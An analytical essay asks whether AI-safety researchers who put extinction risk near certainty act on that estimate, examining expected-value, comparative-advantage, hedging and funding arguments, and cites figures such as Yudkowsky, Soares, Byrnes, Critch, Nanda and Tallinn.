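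Another commenter replied that human values do not work like this. That commenter would refuse a year of torture if it improved the chance of a good future only by an astronomically small amount, and might have given up alignment research at the odds Yudkowsky seemed to accept. So premise 1 describes some people accurately. But two researchers who both put doom at 99% could choose differently if only one of them decides by counting expected lives. Critics who infer a lower credence in doom from a researcher's choice to stay assume that the researcher weighs lives as this commenter does.

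Near-certainty does not by itself favour policy over technical work. Suppose technical work would multiply the odds of survival by 1.1, and the same amount of campaigning would multiply them by 1.05. If the chance of survival is 50%, technical work would add about 2.4 percentage points and campaigning about 1.2. If it is 1%, they would add about 0.10 and 0.05 points respectively. Technical work adds about twice as much in both cases, because the two gains shrink by almost the same factor.

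How the options rank can depend on why a person is pessimistic. Someone who believes governments will never act should expect little from campaigning, and someone who believes alignment is far too hard should expect little from research. Roman Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible, so on his view alignment work does not improve the odds at all, and the small-chance reply could not justify his doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is compatible with research having some value but does not imply that it is the best use of anyone's time.

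Yudkowsky had earlier used the same reasoning about odds to argue for giving up. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones and whose head has no interest in security. She tells Coral, a security expert, that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to 0%. Coral thinks that at some point people have to "give up on what can't be salvaged", and suggests that Amber might look for a different project with a better leader. But Coral says it could make sense to look for ways to improve a 15% chance of success.

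Amber can abandon the company because somebody else might build safer drones. A pessimist about AI can't abandon the effort to save humanity in the same way, because humanity has no other planet to turn to. But the pessimist can switch from one way of preventing doom to another, and Coral's advice applies to that choice. If she thinks alignment research almost certainly won't succeed in time but a ban might, she should usually work on the ban. The small-chance reply is therefore a much better defence of working to prevent doom than of working on alignment in particular.

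### Whether it justifies any long shot

If a 1% chance of saving everyone is worth a career, a one-in-a-million chance might be too. *On expected utility, part 2* gives an argument that people who accept ordinary gambles are committed to accepting long shots. Suppose you can save one person for certain, or flip a coin that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails. You choose the coin and it lands heads, but before you save the five, you are offered another flip that saves fifteen people on heads and nobody on tails. Somebody who would accept both offers should also accept them as a package at the start, which means giving up the certainty of saving one person for a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen.

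The prize can keep tripling. After seven flips, the chance of winning is below 1% and the prize is 3,645 lives. After twenty flips, the chance is below one in a million and the prize is about 5.8 billion lives, which is most of the people now alive. But a person can refuse to continue at some point. Before the twentieth flip she would have nearly two billion lives secured, and she might reasonably prefer keeping them to an even chance of 5.8 billion, though someone who counts only expected lives would have no reason to stop.

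In an earlier text, which one reader of the 2022 post quoted, Yudkowsky rejected "Pascalian reasoning" about threats to humanity. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky accepted that one more dollar or researcher usually makes only a tiny difference, because any large project divides into small contributions. He objected to using the size of the prize to end the discussion when the *whole route* to a good outcome had only a tiny chance. By 2022 he was describing humanity's whole route to survival as close to hopeless, so his objection now applied to his own case.

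Bensinger thought that a 1 in 100 chance was obviously far too high for humanity to give up on its future, but that if the chance was unimaginably small, multiplying it by five would obviously not be worth the work. That leaves a very wide range, and he did not say where in it people should stop. Kevin Roose remembered Yudkowsky giving a 0.5% chance of survival, which is close to Bensinger's 1 in 100. In the post itself, Yudkowsky counted it as progress if developers tried a scheme whose chance of working was more like 0.1% than zero, so his estimate at the time may have been even lower. At 0.1%, the illustrative effort in the table would save about 800,000 expected lives, or 1,600 for each of 500 researchers.

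The more serious weakness of the small-chance reply is that it supports every long shot equally. An inventor with a crank scheme for controlling superintelligence can also say that humanity is at stake and that his chance is not zero. Yudkowsky pointed out in his earlier text that if one project has only a tiny chance of saving the world, there should be another with a better chance. The stakes can explain why a person works on the problem at all, but she needs a different reason for choosing her particular project.

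### When several things must all go right

Ladish expects that any plan for survival will need several things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Suppose survival requires that researchers find a working alignment method (a 50% chance) and that companies are patient enough to use it (a 2% chance). If the two are independent, the chance of survival is 50% × 2% = 1%.

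*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) shows that when a small probability is the product of several others, its log-odds are approximately the sum of their logarithms. This is because the log-odds of *p* are log *p* − log(1 − *p*), and log(1 − *p*) is almost zero when *p* is small. Doubling any one of those probabilities therefore adds about one bit to the log-odds, so log-odds remain a sensible measure for a near-certain pessimist.

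But work on any one requirement can add only a limited number of bits, because no chance can rise above 100%. In this example, completely solving the alignment problem would raise the chance of survival only from 1% to 2%, and technical researchers would then have nothing left to contribute. People working to make companies more patient could add more than five bits. If survival also depends on things that research cannot change, the threshold model overstates what technical work can achieve, because it assumes that research can keep adding log-odds until survival is nearly certain.

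The best place to work also depends on how the parts of the plan fit together. In the example above, multiplying the odds of finding an alignment method by 1.1 would add about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival. Multiplying the odds that companies are patient by the same factor would add about 0.10 percentage points. When every requirement has to be met, the least likely one can be the best to work on, if effort can still improve its odds.

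Now suppose that either route would be enough, with a 0.1% chance of solving alignment in time and a 0.9% chance of a lasting ban. Multiplying the odds of alignment by 1.1 would add about 0.01 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while doing the same for the ban would add about 0.09, so here the likelier route is the better one to work on. A pessimist who thinks alignment is nearly impossible therefore has a good reason to work on it if nobody can survive without it, but a poor reason if a ban would be enough.

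In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Someone who saw so little hope in restraint alone had a reason to keep working on alignment despite terrible odds. His view in 2026, that only an enforced international ban can prevent extinction, gives much less reason for technical work.

### Whether hope means a lower credence

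People who think success is very unlikely often do nothing, even when they would prefer to try. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three ways to overcome this. A person can change her psychology so that she can act despite long odds, but this is very hard. She can change her beliefs by persuading herself that something she does will make survival likely, which the author calls "hope". Or she can change her goal from survival to improving its log-odds, which is what Yudkowsky proposed.

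Hope in this sense does lower a person's credence in doom. If a researcher talked herself into thinking that her plan would probably work but still told journalists that the chance of doom was 99%, critics would be right that she did not believe her number. According to the author, the false belief would also distort her other beliefs, because people infer one belief from another, and she would start making poor predictions about AI in general. In his post, Yudkowsky similarly warns against planning for a conveniently easier world.

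Ladish uses the word "hope" differently, for a feeling he gets from imagining a wonderful future, which helps him get up in the morning. He thinks he can feel it without changing his estimate, just as a cancer patient can hope to recover and still write her will. One reader nevertheless suspected "some subtle denial" in the idea of playing to one's outs. An observer could look for denial in a researcher's plans. If every plan she makes depends on her favourite method working, she is acting on better odds than she states. If she also prepares for its failure, her cheerfulness is little evidence of the odds she really expects.

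Changing the goal would make her credence even harder to infer. A person who only wanted to add bits of log-odds would have the same reason to work whether her credence was 99% or 50%, so her continued work would not be evidence of either. But this would be a strange thing to want for its own sake. Another forum writer imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. He may settle for less if he aims to make a dignified attempt at opening the door than if he aims to get her out.

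Yudkowsky does not seem to have fully replaced one goal with the other. Each bit counts the same at any odds, so someone who cared only about bits would have no reason to work less as the odds got worse. Yudkowsky says that he did work less, and that effort mattered more when survival looked closer to 50%.

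## The reply that people do the work they are best at

A pessimist who thinks a ban on superintelligence is more likely to work than alignment research may still do the research because she is good at it and would make a poor campaigner. This reply appeals to *comparative advantage*, which means being better placed for one kind of work than for another, relative to other people. For example, a surgeon may believe that clean water saves more lives than surgery and vote for better water pipes, but she can still save more people by operating than by laying pipes herself.

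A researcher can similarly think that policy work is generally more promising, and advise most newcomers to do it, while contributing more through research herself. If so, she has no better option than research, and the critics' third premise is false.

### When retraining pays

Suppose a researcher adds 2 arbitrary units a year to humanity's log-odds of survival through her research. If she moved to policy today, she would add only 1 unit a year, because she doesn't know how laws get made and no legislator knows her. If she first spent two years learning, she would add nothing in that time and 4 units a year afterward.

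If superintelligence is *T* years away, she adds 2*T* units by staying and *T* by switching untrained. She adds 4(*T* − 2) by retraining, or nothing if fewer than two years remain. Staying and retraining add the same amount at *T* = 4, so retraining is better only if more than four years remain.

| Years left | Stays in research | Switches untrained | Retrains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
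| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 32 |

This calculation does not depend on how likely she thinks doom is, because pessimism reduces the gains from both research and policy. So someone who puts doom at 99% and expects superintelligence in three years should stay in research, while one who puts doom at 20% and expects superintelligence in fifteen years should retrain. The calculation also doesn't show whether she should work on the problem at all, since it only compares ways of doing so.

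Short timelines discourage other slow investments too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

Few people are sure how much time is left, though, and uncertainty favours retraining. Suppose the researcher thinks that one year and seven years are equally likely. If she knew she had four years, the average of the two, the options would tie. But staying gives her 2 or 14 units, an average of 8, while retraining gives her 0 or 20, an average of 10. Even somebody who gave a 55% chance to three years and a 45% chance to ten would do better to retrain, with an average of 16.6 units against 12.3 for staying. That person would agree with Nate Soares that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade.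 So to justify staying, the researcher has to be fairly confident that the end will come very soon, rather than just expect it soon.

The excuse that there is too little time to retrain also becomes less convincing each time it is repeated. A researcher who stayed because she expected only three more years, and who is still there ten years later, would have done better to retrain at the start. Anyone could make that mistake once, but if she has given the same reason every three years, either she is a poor forecaster or the forecast was never her reason for staying.

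### Two people who explain their choice of work

Steven Byrnes, a physicist at the Astera Institute, is one of the few people at the threshold of near-certainty who work full time on technical alignment. Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* gives Byrnes's p(doom) as 90%. Byrnes expects the dangerous systems to learn in roughly the way a human brain does, and he studies the brain circuits behind compassion and other social instincts, hoping that programmers could build something similar into an AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he says that a technical plan would not be enough, because developers might ignore it or lose out to less careful competitors. But he calls it an ingredient in the solution and says, "that's where my comparative advantage is".

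He can give some evidence for this. He told Shapira that he hates management and hands-on work and is bad at both, but likes arguing patiently about technical points online, which he has done for some twenty years. He took up AI safety, a field he had not trained in, as a hobby around 2018 or 2019 and taught himself neuroscience, at first in his free time, so he had no unproductive years. He also had time to learn, since he expects AGI in his lifetime but not in the next year or two. However, he is sceptical of campaigns for a pause. If he thinks policy is less promising anyway, he doesn't need comparative advantage to explain why he prefers research.

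Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley researcher slightly below the line for near-certainty, made the more surprising choice to run a company that uses AI to research patients' health questions and prepare them for doctors' appointments. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and another 50% to a slower process in which machines take over one industry after another until the economy no longer sustains human life. He thinks technical work on making AI obedient would not stop the slower process, because some people would willingly let machines replace humanity. He wants to strengthen industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare.

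His figures give him a reason to concentrate on the slower danger. Removing the risk of losing control of an early AGI would raise humanity's chance from 15% to only about 23%, if the slower danger stayed as likely as before among the survivors. (Of every 65 cases in which humanity gets past the early danger, 15 end well.) Removing the slower danger instead would raise it to 65%. Readers on the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared as *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, doubted that a healthcare company could do much to remove that danger. One asked how humans would hold on to their influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it, and another wrote that the plan had never been convincing. Critch replied to the first that he gives humanity about a 15% chance of managing it, and that he is most motivated to increase that chance.

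His case also shows that the deadline in the retraining example need not be the arrival of AGI. In 2024 he put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before the end of 2029. If that were the deadline, he would have had little more than the four years retraining takes to break even. But he expects humanity's fate in the slower process to be settled mostly in the 2030s, so a company that takes years to grow could still matter.

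Critch thinks he has been relatively good at anticipating technology and the problems it brings, and should therefore keep working on problems about five years away. He does not claim a special gift for healthcare. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Andrew Critch* that he has a doctorate in algebraic geometry and has worked at MIRI and as an algorithmic trader. Critch also says that many more people now work on loss of control than when he started, though he still spends a day or a day and a half each week on it. He would find it rewarding to help patients even if humanity later destroyed itself. With that motive, he might do the same job whether he put the probability of doom at 85% or 20%, so the job is weak evidence of his credence.

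### Claiming an advantage after the fact

Almost anyone can claim a comparative advantage in the job they already have, because years of practice have made them better at it and they don't know how good they would be at anything else. Critics can't easily disprove the claim, but they can check whether the person acts as though it were true. A researcher who stays only because of her training should encourage people without it to go into policy, and she should reconsider staying if her research goes badly.

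Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used comparative advantage to argue that many researchers should change jobs. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), they recommended that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers work on delaying dangerous AI, up from their estimate of about 20%. Their examples included explaining the risks to AI labs and building tests to detect dangerous models. They thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, a median researcher who gave one of the best researchers an extra week would achieve about as much as in a year of her own research. They thought six to twelve months of trying is often enough to tell whether someone has a reasonable chance of being among the best.

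If they are right, comparative advantage is a good reason for a few exceptional people to stay in alignment research, but a poor one for most of their colleagues. In a reply to Akash Wasil, a reader called Linch did a rough calculation that favours staying, guessing that there were 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable. One more researcher increases alignment research by 1 part in 300, but a person who cancels out the work of one developer slows AI by only 1 part in 30,000. A researcher would therefore have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching. But this assumes that each person who leaves research offsets a single developer, and a test that leads a whole company to delay a model could offset thousands.

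The two unproductive years in the retraining example may also be too many, because some skills transfer. Larsen and colleagues think that alignment research especially requires abstract thinking and the ability to stay confused for a long time, while buying time depends more on clear communication and skill in designing experiments. Knowledge of machine learning and safety arguments is about equally useful in both. *One person's worth of mental energy for AI doom aversion jobs*, a forum post about choosing between the two careers, adds that technical experience gives a person credibility in policy, but not vice versa. If retraining took one year instead of two, it would be worthwhile whenever more than two years remained.

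People who appeal to their skills also need to say how much better they are at their current work. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research* proposes that people choose the most important work unless they have good reason to think that differences in personal fit outweigh the large differences in importance. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good.) If someone equally good at both would achieve ten times as much in policy as in research, a researcher needs to be more than ten times better at research than at policy to justify staying. The author later added a note saying that policy now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so. Anyone who changed their mind in the same way would need a larger advantage than before to justify staying in research.

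A community can also neglect important work when each member does what she was trained to do. *Safety concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance* grants that effective altruists tend to be better suited to technical work, but argues that as a group they neglect advocacy. If a movement attracts mostly programmers and mathematicians, and they all do what they are best at, its mix of work will reflect who joined more than what the problem requires.

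### Saying publicly that it should stop

A researcher who works full time on alignment could still take an afternoon to write that she wants AI development to stop. She would need no retraining, so comparative advantage can't explain a failure to do it. If she stays silent, her silence might be better evidence of her beliefs than her job is.

In 2025 two writers on the forum LessWrong pressed this point on safety researchers at frontier labs. They thought many of these researchers privately preferred a ban to the present race, and urged them to say so in public, though not necessarily to resign. A researcher could stay and say she would rather everybody stopped, but until they did, she was trying to make the race less dangerous. The writers compared this to the Cold War, when the United States did not disarm on its own but made clear it would support mutual limits. They also wanted others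 to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of people who join and keep quiet. Outsiders, they argued, cannot tell whether a quiet researcher wants to reduce the risk or wants an enjoyable, well-paid job.

Some lab employees did as asked. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that it seemed really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid this. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the status quo. This employee regularly said such things inside the company and found that it did them little harm, but expected other labs to be less tolerant.

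Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined. He did not think a ban was politically feasible, or that alignment was so hard that every plan based on current methods must fail. He expected a public statement to either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less, though he wasn't afraid of losing his job. He thought circulating a memo would be a better way to change opinion inside a lab.

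Soares disagreed with him about the effects. He said that outsiders, including elected officials, notice when people at the labs talk about risk but never ask the world to stop everyone, including themselves. He thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for others to ask for this. He suggested that researchers mention it in passing whenever they give interviews, and look for another job if their employer then stops them from speaking about their research. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with Soares and remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they didn't much care whether they stayed.

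Nanda's doubts about a ban are enough to explain why he didn't call for one. Someone who thinks current methods might work is also not a near-certain pessimist. Nanda's worry about losing influence is harder to assess, because an employee may well know better than outsiders how his managers would react, but he also has a personal interest in concluding that he should keep quiet. Either way, a person who stays silent for fear of the consequences may believe in the danger as firmly as one who speaks.

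Speaking has since become easier. In July 2026, lab employees published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, so their staff presumably ran little risk by signing. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter withheld their names, even though the letter asked only for the ability to slow down later. Soares called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. Zvi thinks the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers want a halt.

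Gao and Nanda both signed. Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down to survive. Nanda wrote that a change of pace might be needed and that it was obviously good to have the option. They differed in the same way in 2025, which is some evidence that Nanda held back then partly because he disagreed, and not only because he feared the consequences. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This makes it harder for an employee who wants a slowdown but says nothing to argue that only troublemakers say such things.

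None of this counts against Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares or Roman Yampolskiy, who all publicly call for a ban. Byrnes doubts that campaigning for a pause is the answer, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he would much prefer AGI to come later rather than sooner.

### Giving money

A researcher who lacks the skills for policy work could still fund it. In the retraining example, an experienced campaigner adds 4 units a year. If the researcher could take a better-paid job and cover such a campaigner's salary, she would add 4 units a year from the first year, twice what she adds by research, so short timelines would not be an objection. She might answer that she couldn't earn enough, or that campaign groups lack good people rather than money.

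A pessimist's talent for research may explain why she works in it, but that talent is not a reason for her to donate to research. If she thinks a ban is the best hope and still gives money to alignment projects, comparative advantage does not explain why. Nor does it explain why wealthy pessimists fund alignment research, since they could as easily fund a campaign for a ban. They need a different reason, such as hedging in case they are wrong about how hard alignment is.

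## Hedging against being wrong, by researchers and by funders

*Hedging* means putting effort or money into possibilities one thinks unlikely, in case one's main view is wrong. A farmer who expects a dry summer may hedge by planting one field with a crop that needs rain. Similarly, a researcher who expects alignment to fail can hedge by working on it in case it is easier than she thinks.

### Two answers to the same question

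Suppose a researcher concludes from her own arguments about AI that the chance of doom is 99%. That figure is her *personal-model credence*. She also knows that she has been wrong before and that well-informed people disagree with her. Her *overall credence*, which takes this into account, may be lower.

Michael Aird drew a similar distinction in *Independent impressions* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His "independent impression" of something is what he would believe if he took no account of what other people believe or how good their judgement is. He can still use their reasons, as far as he knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. His "all-things-considered belief" takes that fact into account too. (An independent impression can already include some allowance for one's own mistakes, so it is not quite the same as a personal-model credence.)

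The idea is older than Aird's post. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the same forum, Rolf Nelson complained on the blog Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Gregory Lewis later wrote of a "credence by my lights" and a "credence all things considered". Philosophers have discussed the idea too. *Six Roles for Inclination* opens with a case in which you judge that something is true, learn that most experts disagree and conclude that they are probably right. But it still seems true to you, because you can't find the flaw in your reasoning. The paper's thesis is that such inclinations are useful, partly because they can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

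A pessimist can therefore report her personal-model credence in good faith, and it may be the more useful number for anyone collecting opinions. If ten researchers each moved halfway towards the group's average before answering a survey, they would seem to agree far more than their separate reasoning warrants. Aird thinks people should feel comfortable reporting their independent impressions even when experts disagree, but he says his all-things-considered belief guides his own research and career decisions. If a pessimist does the same, her work reflects her all-things-considered belief, and critics are wrong to compare it with her stated 99%.

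### How a little doubt changes 99%

Suppose the researcher gives 90% weight to her own model, which implies a 99% chance of doom, and 10% to other views, which imply 30%. Her overall credence in doom is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 30% = 92.1%.

Her estimate of humanity's chance of survival is now 7.9% instead of 1%. Seven of those percentage points come from the case where her model is wrong (10% × 70%), and only 0.9 from the case where it is right. Nearly nine tenths of that chance therefore depends on her being mistaken, so it is reasonable for her to ask what would help if she is.

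| Weight on her own model | Overall credence in doom | Chance of survival | Share of that chance where her model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 1% | None |
| 99% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 41% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 89% |
| 80% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 95% |
| 60% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 98% |

If she gives her own model less than about 87% weight, her overall credence falls below 90%. At 60% weight, she is well inside the high-estimate group, although her own arguments still yield 99%.

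Some forecasters combine opinions by averaging their log-odds, which gives very confident people more influence. This method would put her chance of catastrophe at 98.3% with 90% weight on her own model, and at 91.8% with 60%. But it is the wrong method if the weights are her chances of being right or wrong. Someone who sees a 40% chance that her model is wrong, and a 70% chance of survival if it is, must put her overall chance of survival at 28% or more.

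By the same arithmetic, her doubt raises the expected value of alignment research. Suppose, as before, that several years of work by all technical alignment researchers would multiply the chance of survival by 1.1, whichever view is right. The work would add about 0.1 percentage points if her model is right and about 2 if it is wrong. With 90% weight on her model, the expected gain is about 0.29 points. That is nearly three times what she would expect if she were sure of her model, and more than two thirds of it comes from the possibility that her model is wrong.

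Not every doubt is a reason to do this kind of work, though. Suppose her 10% consists of a 7% chance that AI is harmless whatever anyone does and a 3% chance that doom is unavoidable for some reason she has overlooked. Her overall credence is still 92.1%, but alignment research achieves nothing in either case. If she doubts her view that governments will never act, she should hedge by campaigning. Hedging is a reason to do alignment research only if she might be wrong about how hard alignment is and more research could then decide the outcome.

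Other people may also be covering those worlds already. One of Aird's readers argued that people should let their independent impressions guide their careers, because a community whose members all act on similar all-things-considered beliefs could put too much effort into the most likely scenario. For example, if 90 researchers find one theory convincing and 10 find another, and they all defer to the group, all 100 may work on the first. If they follow their own impressions, 10 will work on the second.

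Hedging is harder for a near-certain pessimist to justify because most technical researchers are not near-certain of doom, so they already work on the assumption that alignment might be feasible. If she joins them, she adds one more person to the possibility that already gets the most attention, when she could be doing the work that makes most sense if her own view is right. She might answer that her research would differ from theirs, for instance because she is harder to reassure, but then she needs to say what that research is.

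### What the critics gain

If a researcher says catastrophe is 99% likely but hedges by planning her life as if it were 71% likely, her critics are partly right, because she acts on better odds than she states.

They would be wrong to call her a liar for that, since her arguments do lead to 99%. Whether she misleads people depends on what they think she is telling them. The figure is an accurate answer to a colleague who asks what she makes of the arguments. But a journalist who asks how likely people are to die will probably print 99% as her forecast, so she should tell him that her overall figure is lower.

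The concession is also small in many cases, since at 92% she is still a near-certain pessimist by either measure.

### Which number Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky are reporting

Neither Roman Yampolskiy nor Eliezer Yudkowsky says whether his figure is a personal-model credence or an overall one. Yampolskiy comes closer, because he ties his 99% to his own argument that nobody can control superintelligence, which makes it look like a personal-model credence. He could consistently act on a lower overall figure, but his current work hardly needs that explanation, since he no longer looks for ways to control superintelligence.

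Yudkowsky's 99.5% is harder to classify because Kevin Roose reported only the number. In the "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky described surviving worlds as ones where a miracle appears and "the model broke in a positive direction". That suggests he had already counted the chance of being wrong when he judged the outlook close to hopeless, but it does not show that he had moved his estimate towards the views of people who disagree with him.

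If 99.5% was his overall credence in doom, he could give at most about 0.7% weight to views that imply a 30% chance of it, even if his own model implied certain doom. In the discussion of the post, one participant said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky put the chance of success as low as one in a billion, and called that a crazy number to hold. Someone who did hold it could give those other views a weight of at most about 1 in 700 million.

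Yudkowsky doesn't let doubt raise his hopes much because, he wrote, when people attempt something very difficult and hard to understand, the errors in their model don't usually help them. An amateur who misunderstands something about electricity when he rewires his house will rarely find that the house is safer than he thought. Suppose that only a fifth of the researcher's 10% chance of being wrong leads to the 30% chance of doom, while the rest makes doom certain. Her overall credence in doom is then 97.7% instead of 92.1%.

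This is a good reply to someone who says only that any argument might contain a mistake. It works less well against the disagreement of other AI researchers. Most who reject Yudkowsky's conclusion think the danger is smaller than he does, so giving weight to their judgement would lower his estimate. He would need to explain why their judgement deserves almost no weight, and the difficulty of the problem is not a sufficient reason.

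### Planning for a convenient world

Yudkowsky also objects to a kind of planning that is easily confused with hedging. A researcher concludes that everyone will die unless something lucky happens, such as ordinary training methods producing trustworthy systems by accident. She reasons that her work can matter only if it does happen, so she may as well plan as though it will. Yudkowsky accepts that things sometimes go better than expected, but he thinks the good luck is much less likely to be the particular miracle somebody picked in advance. He wrote that people who plan this way have "walked out of the reality" in which a real miracle might occur. In his view, the people who can use unexpected luck are those who kept looking at how bad their situation was and so had the resources and the sanity to respond.

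For example, suppose the researcher's 10% chance of being wrong consists of twenty possibilities, each with a probability of 0.5%. If she plans for only one of them, she is prepared for only a twentieth of the 10% that was supposed to justify her hedging. Convenient assumptions also tend to accumulate. She may assume that a simple alignment method exists, that the leading company will use it, and that its rivals will wait. If each has a 1 in 5 chance given the ones before it, she is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 125.

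A person can hedge without making this mistake, because hedging does not require believing that the unlikely thing will happen. A farmer who plants one field for rain still expects drought and keeps her irrigation pump. Likewise, a researcher who hedges should be able to say how likely she thinks the favourable possibility is, and to give a reason for that estimate other than that her work would be pointless without it. She should prefer research that would help in many of the ways she might be wrong, and give it up if the evidence turns against all of them, which someone who simply assumes a convenient world has no reason to do.

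She also has to check what her hedge does if her main view is right. In the running example, alignment research adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival by helping in the worlds where she is mistaken. Suppose the research also helps companies build powerful AI sooner, and that this lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0.78% in the worlds where her model is right. Those worlds have 90% of the weight, so the overall loss is also about 0.2 percentage points, which cancels the hedge's benefit. The risk is greatest for alignment work that also makes AI more useful to customers.

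A reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled Nate Soares advising, roughly, that a plan you don't wholeheartedly believe in should count as worth nothing, which would rule out most hedging of this kind. If people do poor research on ideas they expect to fail, a pessimist may be poorly suited to carry out her own hedge. A funder can avoid this problem by paying someone who believes in the idea.

### What Jaan Tallinn believes

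Donations should be better evidence than careers of the odds people expect, since a donor can switch causes without retraining. But no large funder of AI safety work appears to have stated a credence in doom of 90% or more, so large funders' donations can't show what near-certain pessimists, the people critics most want to examine, really expect.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, comes fairly close. In a late April 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said that he tries not to be very explicit about his p(doom), to avoid creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he also said that if he stopped dealing with AI risk completely and spent his time dancing, humanity would be "80% doomed or something". He has not stopped, so if he thinks his efforts help at all, his actual estimate should be somewhat lower, though he is a high-estimate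 funder either way.

Tallinn also told his interviewers that he doesn't lose sleep over AI, because his intuitions have never caught up with his reasoning. Some friends want him to train himself to feel more alarmed, which they say would make him more effective. He thinks they are probably right but would rather enjoy his life. Despite his calm, his spending suggests that he is worried. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, well above the $42 million he had pledged.

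### Where the money goes

Tallinn gives much of this money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Andrew Critch, the researcher turned healthcare entrepreneur, set up with Tallinn's support. The fund assesses applications and recommends to donors which ones to fund. Its 2026 main round, funded by Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, totaled $63.64 million, more than twice the upper end of its forecast.

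The fund does not divide its grants into technical and policy work. If recipients are sorted by their main activity, roughly a third of the money went to technical research and roughly a quarter to policy, law and advocacy. The rest included grants for forecasting, journalism, biosecurity, research on ageing and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The technical third includes tests of AI models and secure hardware, so the share for alignment research itself is smaller.

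Both donors funded groups with conflicting strategies. Simplex, which studies how neural networks represent the world, received $647,000. PauseAI Global, which wants AI development to halt, received about $1.5 million, two thirds of it from Tallinn. Tallinn is also putting at least $5 million into a prize for frontier labs that start inspecting one another's security. Such inspections could be useful whether or not alignment is feasible.

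His stated priorities are just as mixed. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, he wants both to restrict AI, through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, and to support constructive work such as safety specifications and AI for healthcare.

A funder could spread his money this way without being unsure of anything, because the first million dollars given to a neglected field usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each doubling of spending on alignment research adds a fixed benefit, and each doubling of spending on campaigning for a ban adds three times as much. A donor then does best by giving a quarter of his budget to research and three quarters to campaigning, even though campaigning is the better cause. So a donor who expects doom may give some money to research without having much hope for it. We could infer that he thought research had much better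 prospects than a ban only if he gave it nearly everything.

The fund's procedure makes it even harder to infer one person's beliefs from its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that twelve evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation. Tallinn, the only donor in that round, set how far he wanted to defer to each of them. Software combined these judgements into proposed grants, which he could then adjust. It also simulated a thirteenth evaluator whose views were the average of the other twelve. Much like the researcher in the weighting example, but with money instead of probabilities, Tallinn gives some weight to his own judgement and some to that of people who see things differently.

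Soares was one of six evaluators on the round's main track. If he is a near-certain pessimist, this is the closest these records come to showing one directing large sums. The fund published only the track's combined recommendations. The five largest, each at least $754,000, were for AI forecasting, screening of DNA orders, Lightcone, AI policy and biosecurity. The track recommended much less for individual alignment projects, such as $251,000 for a programme led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat and $80,000 for the research group Timaeus. We would expect these recommendations from evaluators with little faith in alignment research, but the other five could have produced them without Soares.

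*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the $34 million in the whole 2025 round went to AI, but it does not separate technical work from policy.

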